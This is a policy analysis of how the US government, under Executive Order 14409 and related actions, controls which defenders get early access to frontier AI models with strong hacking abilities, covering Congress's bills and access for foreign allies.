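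The Commerce Department had a less visible role. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release since 2024, with the companies' consent, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In May the department announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026). *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said CAISI soon had to take down an announcement of new testing agreements because the White House was still working out its own order.

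People at the leading developers told Axios that they wanted to work with the government to get defensive tools to defenders faster. They also hoped to avoid harsher measures by cooperating.

### What section 3 of the order says

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after refusing to sign a very similar draft in May because he thought it was too much like regulation. Section 3, which covers the models that are best at hacking, made the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency) and Homeland Security (through CISA) responsible for setting up a system by 1 August.

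Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, who can advise but have no veto. The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's score without learning the threshold.

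Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules that protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. It can also work with the government to select the trusted partners that get the model early.

Under the text in the Federal Register, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". Axios describes them as a window before public release. The government therefore gets access first, then the trusted partners, then the public. A software maker that wants to check its code with the model could have to wait an extra month, unless the government gets access while the developer is still running its own tests.

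Clause (c) says that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials can still restrict a model under another law, because section 5 of the order leaves agencies' existing powers unchanged.

Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. A water utility therefore can't use the order to sue officials who leave it off the list of trusted partners.

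The order leaves several important questions open:

- what makes an organisation a trusted partner
- who decides if the developer and the government disagree about a partner
- what happens to a developer that refuses to take part

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that the order provides no new money. It warns that the voluntary system will have gaps if a major developer stays out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order also doesn't mention CAISI, which already had about two years' experience testing these models.

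### Thirty days instead of ninety

The May draft gave the government 90 days with a model, while the final order gave it 30. The difference matters to defenders because attackers may be able to download a comparable open-weight model about four months after a closed one comes out.

Suppose those four months start when the developer would otherwise have given the model to its partners, and that the government uses its full window first:

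| | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government's window | 90 days | 30 days |
| Partners' head start if attackers catch up in four months | About 30 days | About 90 days |
| Partners' head start if attackers catch up in eight months | About 150 days | About 210 days |

With a four-month lag, the signed order leaves partners three months. Installing patches typically takes that long, which leaves no time to find flaws or write the patches. The draft would have left partners only one month.

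The order requires only that developers be able to offer access, and doesn't oblige the government to fix any flaws it finds. A longer review might still be worthwhile if the government used it to repair important systems itself.

### The export-control directive

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which were foreign nationals. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic and thought it might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

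The legal basis for the directive was doubtful. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that this rule fits AI models poorly because a model's answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, so a foreign user has only "potential access" to anything sensitive. The Commerce Department's export bureau has said that potential access doesn't count as releasing technology.

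The department could in theory have put the models themselves on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered a model's weights came from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration had rescinded in May 2025.

A company with a good legal case may still prefer to comply, because it will need the same officials' goodwill when it releases its next model and a lawsuit could take longer than the restriction. More than 100 US institutions regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, two weeks after its suspension. Anthropic later made Fable 5 available to the public again.

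### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the day those institutions got Mythos 5 back. The company said the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and that it had told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July the administration cleared the model for broad release, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

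It is unclear how much say the government had in choosing the partners. In its statement, OpenAI mentions only that it shared their names. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, says the federal government vetted them, and Gao reports that officials approved access case by case. All three accounts could be true if OpenAI drew up the list and officials could remove names from it.

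The limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted 12 days, which was too short to help defenders much. A partner with access from the first day might still need a month to set up the model before using it to find and repair flaws. The delay was probably more useful to the government for examining the model than to anyone preparing for its wider release.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House would not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

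Representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House the next day to go through the document. They were still discussing whether to hold another meeting to settle the details, according to Gao, so the document may not have been as final as the announcement suggested. Officials also told them that, for now, the government wouldn't test open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

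Gao names three officials who were leading the work together in August: National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Because no single official was in charge, a developer that disagreed with a decision might not have known whom to ask.

CBS News reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. According to Stan, a coalition of groups from the left and the right had by then asked the White House to publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had been allowed to read it.

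### Who has access

The government hasn't published a list of trusted partners, and there is no official list of the institutions that regained Mythos 5 in June or of OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6. The best-known members of the early group are the companies that Anthropic named when it launched Project Glasswing. The government also has a say in who gets Anthropic's Specialized Access.

Federal agencies need these models too. Section 2 of the order directs CISA to help other agencies get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Three days after signing it, Trump issued NSPM-11, a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service.

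These instructions don't show that the people who defend government networks have the models. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt thought federal agencies were less involved in the early programmes than technology companies. The Defense Department has also been fighting in court to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the Center for American Progress notes. It is hard to see how the department can treat Anthropic as a risk and also give its own staff the best models, which were Anthropic's for part of 2026.

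The NSA's access raises a different problem because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. 30 days of exclusive access to a new model would be long enough to find many unknown flaws, which the agency could report to the software makers or keep for its own use. The order says the government's access will be subject to rules on use, but if those rules exist, they are in the documents the White House hasn't released.

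### The argument that this is licensing without a law

On 26 June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary licensing system, despite what the order said. Its author had predicted this when Trump signed the order, and thought the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had confirmed the prediction. The Center for American Progress, a prominent liberal think tank, reached the same conclusion in August. The Foundation is a technology think tank on the right, so the complaint isn't simply partisan.

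The Center for American Progress argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though it concedes that no single step created one. The government sets the standard that a model must meet, influences who gets it early and decides when the public can have it. Taking part is officially voluntary, but every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June. An analyst at Georgetown University, quoted by Gao, calls this a "soft compliance system", in which a company can't realistically refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk.

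Congress has never passed a law that gives the president this power. Just Security, a legal publication, notes that the order cites no specific statute and predicts that courts would quickly block a permit system that no statute authorizes. But courts can step in only if somebody sues. OpenAI agreed to a request, and a judge can't easily strike one down once a company has accepted it.

The Foundation for American Innovation also complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. This complaint matters more for defenders, because a developer can't build the right safeguards or vet the right partners in advance if the requirements don't exist yet.

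Secret decisions also make favouritism hard to detect. A Center for American Progress article describes hypothetical cases in which the government gives early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic one, or holds back a model while approving a rival in which the president's family has invested. The article gives no evidence that anything like this has happened. In a more ordinary case, a well-connected cybersecurity firm could get a model months before its competitors, and nobody outside would know why.

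The evidence for calling this licensing is strong but limited. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request and launched it after the government agreed, which is how a licence works in practice. But that case and Anthropic's both date from June, before the framework existed. When OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August, it cited its own safety rating. Outsiders can't tell whether the government still decides on each release, because the document that would settle the question is secret.

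The Center for American Progress, one of the critics, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects to a president making that decision alone and in secret.

### The case for government selection

Officials have intelligence that a company can't get. If the NSA learned that a foreign state was preparing to attack the software that controls port cranes, it could put the software's maker at the top of the list for early access without revealing how it knew. It could also warn an AI developer that a respectable-looking applicant is a front for a foreign intelligence service.

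The government can also look for defenders that both companies' programmes have missed. Glasswing's first group included few organisations from power, water or healthcare, and OpenAI mostly waits for defenders to apply. If neither company has admitted the main supplier of control systems for water plants, each may assume that the other has, but an official who can see both lists would notice the omission.

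Companies also have a commercial interest in which customers they admit. The order gives the government a more suitable aim, which is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

There is little public evidence that the government has used these advantages. In April it pushed for fewer Glasswing members. The Foundation for American Innovation describes those allowed to use GPT-5.6 in June as a small set of US companies, and no public evidence shows that officials added a water utility or a hospital. Anthropic, rather than the government, decided to bring more infrastructure companies into Glasswing that month.

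Government selection has risks of its own. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing details of AI models and cyber threats in federal systems creates a target for attackers. Companies may also face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

The James Madison Institute thinks any government control point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, under which developers would give CAISI access to models with important new abilities a few weeks before releasing them. The government would have time to prepare for the threats they pose but no power to stop the release, and Congress wouldn't need to pass a law.

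That proposal handles warning well but does nothing to get models to neglected defenders. A better arrangement would let officials nominate defenders and object to particular applicants, while the developer made the final decision under published criteria. The government could still use its secret information, and defenders wouldn't depend entirely on officials for access. Officials would need the power to overrule a developer only in rare cases, such as when an applicant works for a hostile state.

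### The September accord and the task force

In late September the government turned towards supervising the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centered on independent audits and stronger internal controls.

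Trump also created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026 and has until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's science advisers to report on three kinds of risk, one of which is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

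One of the task force's projects could make the access programmes safer. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system through which developers warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports this plan and a warning from the task force's leaders that they would not tolerate late notification. The system would presumably cover an incident like the leak of Mythos Preview in April. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear how it would punish a company that did not report an incident. The directive of 12 June shows one way the administration might try to do so.

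On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the six companies. Each has agreed to do the following by 31 December:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls

The AI labs are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

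None of the announced commitments covers who gets early access. An auditor could usefully check whether a company applies its admission criteria consistently, or whether it can list every account that accesses a restricted model, but the companies haven't promised to allow either check.

### Publishing the rules

The easiest correction is to publish the framework. It isn't classified, so the White House could release it without revealing the benchmark or the threshold.

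Just before the August meeting, Gao reports, five Democratic senators sent a letter asking how the government evaluates models and why it had restricted Anthropic's. They argued that companies and the public need clear rules instead of White House instructions that keep changing, and asked the administration to work with Congress on a law. As members of the minority party, the senators couldn't force an answer, and two months later the framework was still secret.

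A published framework would help defenders only if it covered how officials choose trusted partners. The government should also say how long a decision takes and give rejected applicants a reason where it safely can.

A good argument for keeping the partners' names secret is that a list would show spies whom to attack. The government could instead publish the number of partners in each sector. Congress could then question an imbalance, such as forty software companies and no water suppliers.

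### Review by the courts

The Center for American Progress wants courts to be able to review any restriction on a model, and Congress to be able to override it. Court review would be a real check on another directive like the one in June, because a judge could decide whether the law gave an agency the power it used and whether the agency followed its own procedures.

Court review would do much less for a defender who is refused early access. Mythos 5 was unavailable for two weeks, and GPT-5.6 was restricted for 12 days. A judge can suspend a government order within days, but usually only for someone who can show urgent harm. A full case can take years, and any head start would end long before then.

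A rejected defender would probably gain more from a fast appeal than from a lawsuit. An official who had no part in the first decision would hear the appeal and answer within a week or two. Courts could then make sure the appeal process was fair without deciding every application. Congress would have to create the right to appeal, because the order rules out any enforceable claim.

### Bills in Congress

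Congress has passed none of its many proposals. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached a full House vote.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July with support from both parties, was an early attempt to regulate frontier models. It would have required independent audits, incident reports and risk management plans, with stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would also have set national standards to avoid rules that differ from state to state.

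Later proposals went further. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles that include a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

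By early December there were three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
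| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a developer needs before release | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Government approval for advanced models | Models that meet federal safety standards |
| Support | Democratic; talks with a Republican continue | Democratic | Bipartisan, with one Republican sponsor |

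Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would, in effect, turn the administration's current approach into law. This would address the complaint that the president is licensing models without Congress, but it wouldn't satisfy people who think licensing itself is a mistake.

The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Open-weight models may match a restricted one within four to eight months, so attackers could catch up with two or more generations of models before the main rules applied. The Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, but most of the standards and procedures meant to guide its use would not apply for over a year.

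A testing requirement can also be much weaker than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan that would make CAISI test models before release but give it no power to block them. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would hardly restrain anyone. The institute also objects that the plan doesn't define "severe risk", and warns that cybersecurity law has had a similar problem. Four years after Congress passed an act on reporting critical incidents, there is still no settled definition of which incidents companies must report.

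The companies want different things from Congress. According to Gao, Anthropic supports mandatory testing and a government power to block high-risk models, even though it was the company the June directive affected. OpenAI wants one national standard instead of different state laws. Google has suggested an independent body, funded by the industry and overseen by the government, to check voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which favour open-weight models, oppose early restrictions on the models themselves.

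As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the three bills address whether a developer may release a model but don't set rules for which defenders should get it first. This is a serious omission because if the government blocks a model completely, defenders lose it too, as Glasswing's members did in June. A law should let the regulator stop a public release while vetted defenders keep their access, unless the model is too dangerous or insecure even for them. It should also include the published criteria and quick appeal that the executive order lacks.

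## Access for defenders in other countries

Whether AI companies or the US government decides who gets the strongest models first, defenders abroad have less say than American defenders, even though they may run the same software. Most of these companies are American, and the US government can overrule them. In July 2026, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun dictating which organisations could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the government approves companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which republished the story.

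### How a flaw abroad can harm users at home

Suppose a small South Korean company makes routers, and American clinics buy them. The company can't use a restricted model to check its code. Criminals use an open-weight model to find a flaw in the router's login page, break into a clinic in Ohio and lock its patient records for ransom. Microsoft's early access to Mythos may have made the clinic's Windows computers safer, but only the router's manufacturer can fix the flaw in the router.

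American users gain when foreign makers of widely used products get access. This argument is weaker for an organisation that uses software but doesn't make any, such as a Portuguese water company, because an attack on it would mostly harm people in Portugal. The case for giving it access depends more on fairness and on how much the United States values an ally's security.

Europeans were worried about the software they import. The Next Web reported that Mythos Preview had found flaws in systems that European banks, governments and infrastructure operators rely on, but that no European institution could see the findings. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank (ECB) demanded access. It is unclear whether the ECB ever got it.

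### Britain and the European Union

A government institute's access to test a model doesn't let other defenders in its country use it. Britain's AISI tested Mythos Preview in April, and that month OpenAI gave the institute GPT-5.4-Cyber to evaluate its hacking ability and safeguards. The results can warn British organisations about what attackers may soon be able to do, but a British hospital can't use AISI's access to search its own systems for flaws.

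ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, waited much longer for Mythos. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the European Commission, the EU's executive, to ask that ENISA be given access. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

Anthropic offered ENISA a place in Project Glasswing around the start of June. The two sides had agreed only in principle and still had to settle how to keep access secure in Europe, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Then the June directive barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. When the government lifted it on 30 June, only US organisations regained access to Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company was still working with officials on access for partners abroad.

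ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). About eight weeks later, attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese open-weight model that matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA doesn't have the newer Mythos 5.1 and that, according to an insider, AISI didn't receive it either.

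OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster than Anthropic did. ENISA already had GPT-5.6-Cyber, and it got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison may make OpenAI look better than it should, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic had never made Mythos 5 generally available.

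OpenAI also gave dozens of European companies access to GPT-5.5, including Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica, the bank BBVA and the security company Sophos, according to Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos so OpenAI rides to the rescue*. These companies can check their own networks and products, so their access may have done more for European security than ENISA's tests have so far. By June OpenAI had partnerships with seven countries, including Australia, Japan and Poland, as well as with EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

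### South Korea, Japan and India

In April a South Korean lawmaker complained that Britain had access to Mythos through AISI while Korea had none, according to Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"*. Meanwhile, the science ministry planned to run simulated attacks with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, and share the flaws it found with Korean experts, DigitalToday's *South Korea's ICT ministry eyes access to Anthropic's Mythos* reported.

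In early June SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, joined Glasswing, and the ministry joined through its internet security agency. Samsung and the chipmaker SK Hynix were still completing Anthropic's security checks, according to Herald Business' *South Korean firms and government agency join Anthropic-led security initiative*. All three companies had invested in Anthropic. These investments would make a rejected Korean competitor suspicious, but they don't show that the companies bought their places, since each is important enough to qualify anyway.

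The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to a WIRED report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said it had no ties to China, although it still lists an investment worth about $17 million in a joint venture with the state-owned carrier China Unicom. But it employed only seven people in China in 2024 and earned about $1.9 million there.

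The concern was apparently about its parent, SK Group, whose companies have large interests in Chinese semiconductors and energy. SK Hynix belongs to the same group, but Tom's Hardware mentions no request to cut off its access. The government may have had intelligence that explains the difference. Without a published reason, another Korean company can't tell what it would have to change to keep its access.

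*Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reports that Japanese banks have been working with Google and Anthropic on AI for cyber defence. Google has also offered Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators early access to Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, a version of its model with stronger security skills. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* says the offer includes CodeMender, which helps find and repair flaws. Japan clearly needs such tools, since in November the government announced an emergency cybersecurity package after attackers broke into dozens of companies and agencies, according to Associated Press' *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026).

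Glasswing's June expansion included India. Edaily names fourteen countries with new members, none of them in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia. The list is incomplete, since Anthropic said there were more than fifteen countries, but defenders in poorer countries seem to have been largely left out.

### Legal powers to obtain a model

The EU can demand access to a model, whereas the US order relies on developers to offer it. RUSI contrasts the two:

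| | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | General-purpose AI models | Models above a hacking threshold |
| Public basis | A published law sets out the powers | The threshold is classified |
| Can officials insist? | Yes, they can require documents and access | No, taking part is officially voluntary |
| Who evaluates | The EU's AI Office or independent experts it appoints | US agencies, led by the NSA on the threshold |
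| What defenders get | Nothing directly | Early access, if the developer and government select them |

The EU AI Act is fairer to developers than the US order because it is published, so they can read what officials may ask for and challenge a request that goes too far. But the US order helps defenders by providing for trusted partners, which Articles 91 and 92 of the Act do not. The Commission could use those articles to examine Mythos, but not to make Anthropic give the model to a defender such as a Portuguese water company.

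The EU's power over these models became enforceable on 2 August. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission said in the spring it would use this power to get Mythos if necessary. ENISA got Mythos by agreement less than six weeks after 2 August. The threat may have helped, but the Commission hasn't said so, and OpenAI had offered the EU access months before anyone could compel it to.

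The AI Office will also need staff to use this power. It began enforcement with a team of 36, The Next Web reports, and it is unclear what would happen if tests found a serious problem. The Commission is working with ENISA on a blueprint for structured access to advanced models and a secure testing platform, which it expects to finish by the end of 2026. Its wider AI cybersecurity plan consists mostly of recommendations and relies on negotiated access to American models, according to Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

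### Do restrictions push countries towards other models?

RUSI argues that the June directive showed allies they could lose a frontier model overnight, which gives them a reason to build their own or rely on open-weight models, many of them Chinese. The European Commission has announced measures to promote technological sovereignty. In Britain, companies including BAE Systems are designing what they call a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America.

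Some of the work on national and regional AI models would have happened anyway. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February, two months before Mythos Preview. Countries also want models that work well in their own languages and keep their data at home. South Korea responded to Mythos by asking for access, because the model outperformed Korean ones.

But a country can ask for American models now while preparing to do without them later. European banks have begun to do this. While Europe was still waiting for Mythos, BNP Paribas expanded its partnership with the French developer Mistral to prepare for AI-powered attacks, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

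Kimi K3.1 Pro has strengthened RUSI's argument. Since November, a bank in Brazil has been able to download this model, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5, without applying to anyone. This is mostly good for the bank, because the model runs on its own machines and no government can switch it off. American developers lose a customer and any chance to monitor how the bank's staff use the model.

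### The case for limiting foreign access

An American company has less control over a member abroad. If one of the member's employees sells exploits, US police may be unable to arrest that person. A foreign government could also order the member to hand over its access. Microsoft faced similar risks with Chinese members of its programme for sharing information about flaws early.

The US government may also want to keep the advantage for its own operations. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos against adversaries' systems, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The NSA can no longer exploit a flaw once a foreign defender repairs it. This may be a motive for limiting access, but it is a poor reason for everyone else who uses the software, including Americans.

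These risks justify checking who owns a foreign member and what its government can demand, but not excluding everyone abroad. The June directive barred even foreign employees of American companies, and ended up cutting off Americans too. Yet Anthropic found in tests that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could identify the same flaws that the report behind the directive showed Fable 5 identifying.

Excluding allies also hurts the United States. Chatham House argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis, such as a global financial crash. Britain's AISI has produced much of the public evidence on how well these models hack, and American officials can use it too.

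### Extending access to allies

At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed exempting "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). France had warned that it was dangerous to deny models to allies that need to protect their energy, water and health networks, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that President Macron expected progress within weeks. But in October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the unpublished US framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

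A diplomat said in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* that the partners in the deal could be countries or companies. Approving whole countries would be quick but careless, because criminals can register companies in allied countries such as Germany. Approving only individual companies would be safer, but a company could still lose access if relations between its government and the US government worsened. A sensible combination would guarantee defenders in allied countries the right to apply on the same terms as Americans, while the developer would still check each applicant.

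A scheme limited to the G7 would leave out South Korea and India, and Chatham House expects a scheme open to only certain countries to increase fears of a security gap. Access alone won't close that gap. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that allies also need tools adapted to their systems and engineers to install them. Some useful work doesn't require a restricted model. The Canadian province of Alberta, for example, has used Claude Opus and Sonnet since 2025 to find and fix flaws in its government systems.

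Developers and governments can also share findings without sharing the model. If Mythos finds a flaw in a Korean router, Anthropic can tell the manufacturer and let Korea's security agency help with the repair. This would address part of Europe's complaint in the spring, though the agency would have to protect a very sensitive list of flaws.

### Shared criteria and mutual recognition

RUSI wants developers and governments to publish common criteria for who counts as a trusted partner and what triggers a review of a model. It would apply familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access they need, only for as long as they need it. Because standards bodies are slow, RUSI suggests agreeing on basic disclosure rules and vocabulary now and leaving formal standards for later. RUSI has a stake in this work because it runs a taskforce on secure access to frontier AI, but the advice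 is sound given how short defenders' head start is.

Common criteria would also help developers resist political pressure, because a developer could point to a rule that its competitors follow too. But SK Telecom might still have lost access under such criteria. The carrier could have met every published condition and been cut off because of secret intelligence, unless the rules also required officials to give some reason and hear an appeal.

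Mutual recognition would go further, letting a defender certified in one country use the certificate in another. A Singaporean testing firm could then apply to an American developer without repeating every check. But criminals would look for the most lenient country. Suppose five countries recognise each other's certificates, and each country's check independently stops 90% of malicious applicants. A gang that applied in all five would have a 41% chance of getting a certificate, compared with 10% if it applied in only one. If one of the five countries stopped only half of malicious applicants, the gang's chance would rise to 67%.

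Countries could reduce this risk by sharing the names of rejected applicants and recognising only checks that are reliable across countries, such as ISO 27001 audits. Local law would still determine which systems a member may test.

None of these agreements would help a defender whose access is suddenly cut off. In 2025, Microsoft promised its European customers that it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud services there. An AI developer could make the same promise, but a lawsuit might outlast the head start. A more useful promise would let members abroad keep using an older model during the dispute, as far as the law allows. Some of Anthropic's early testers kept an older model in June.
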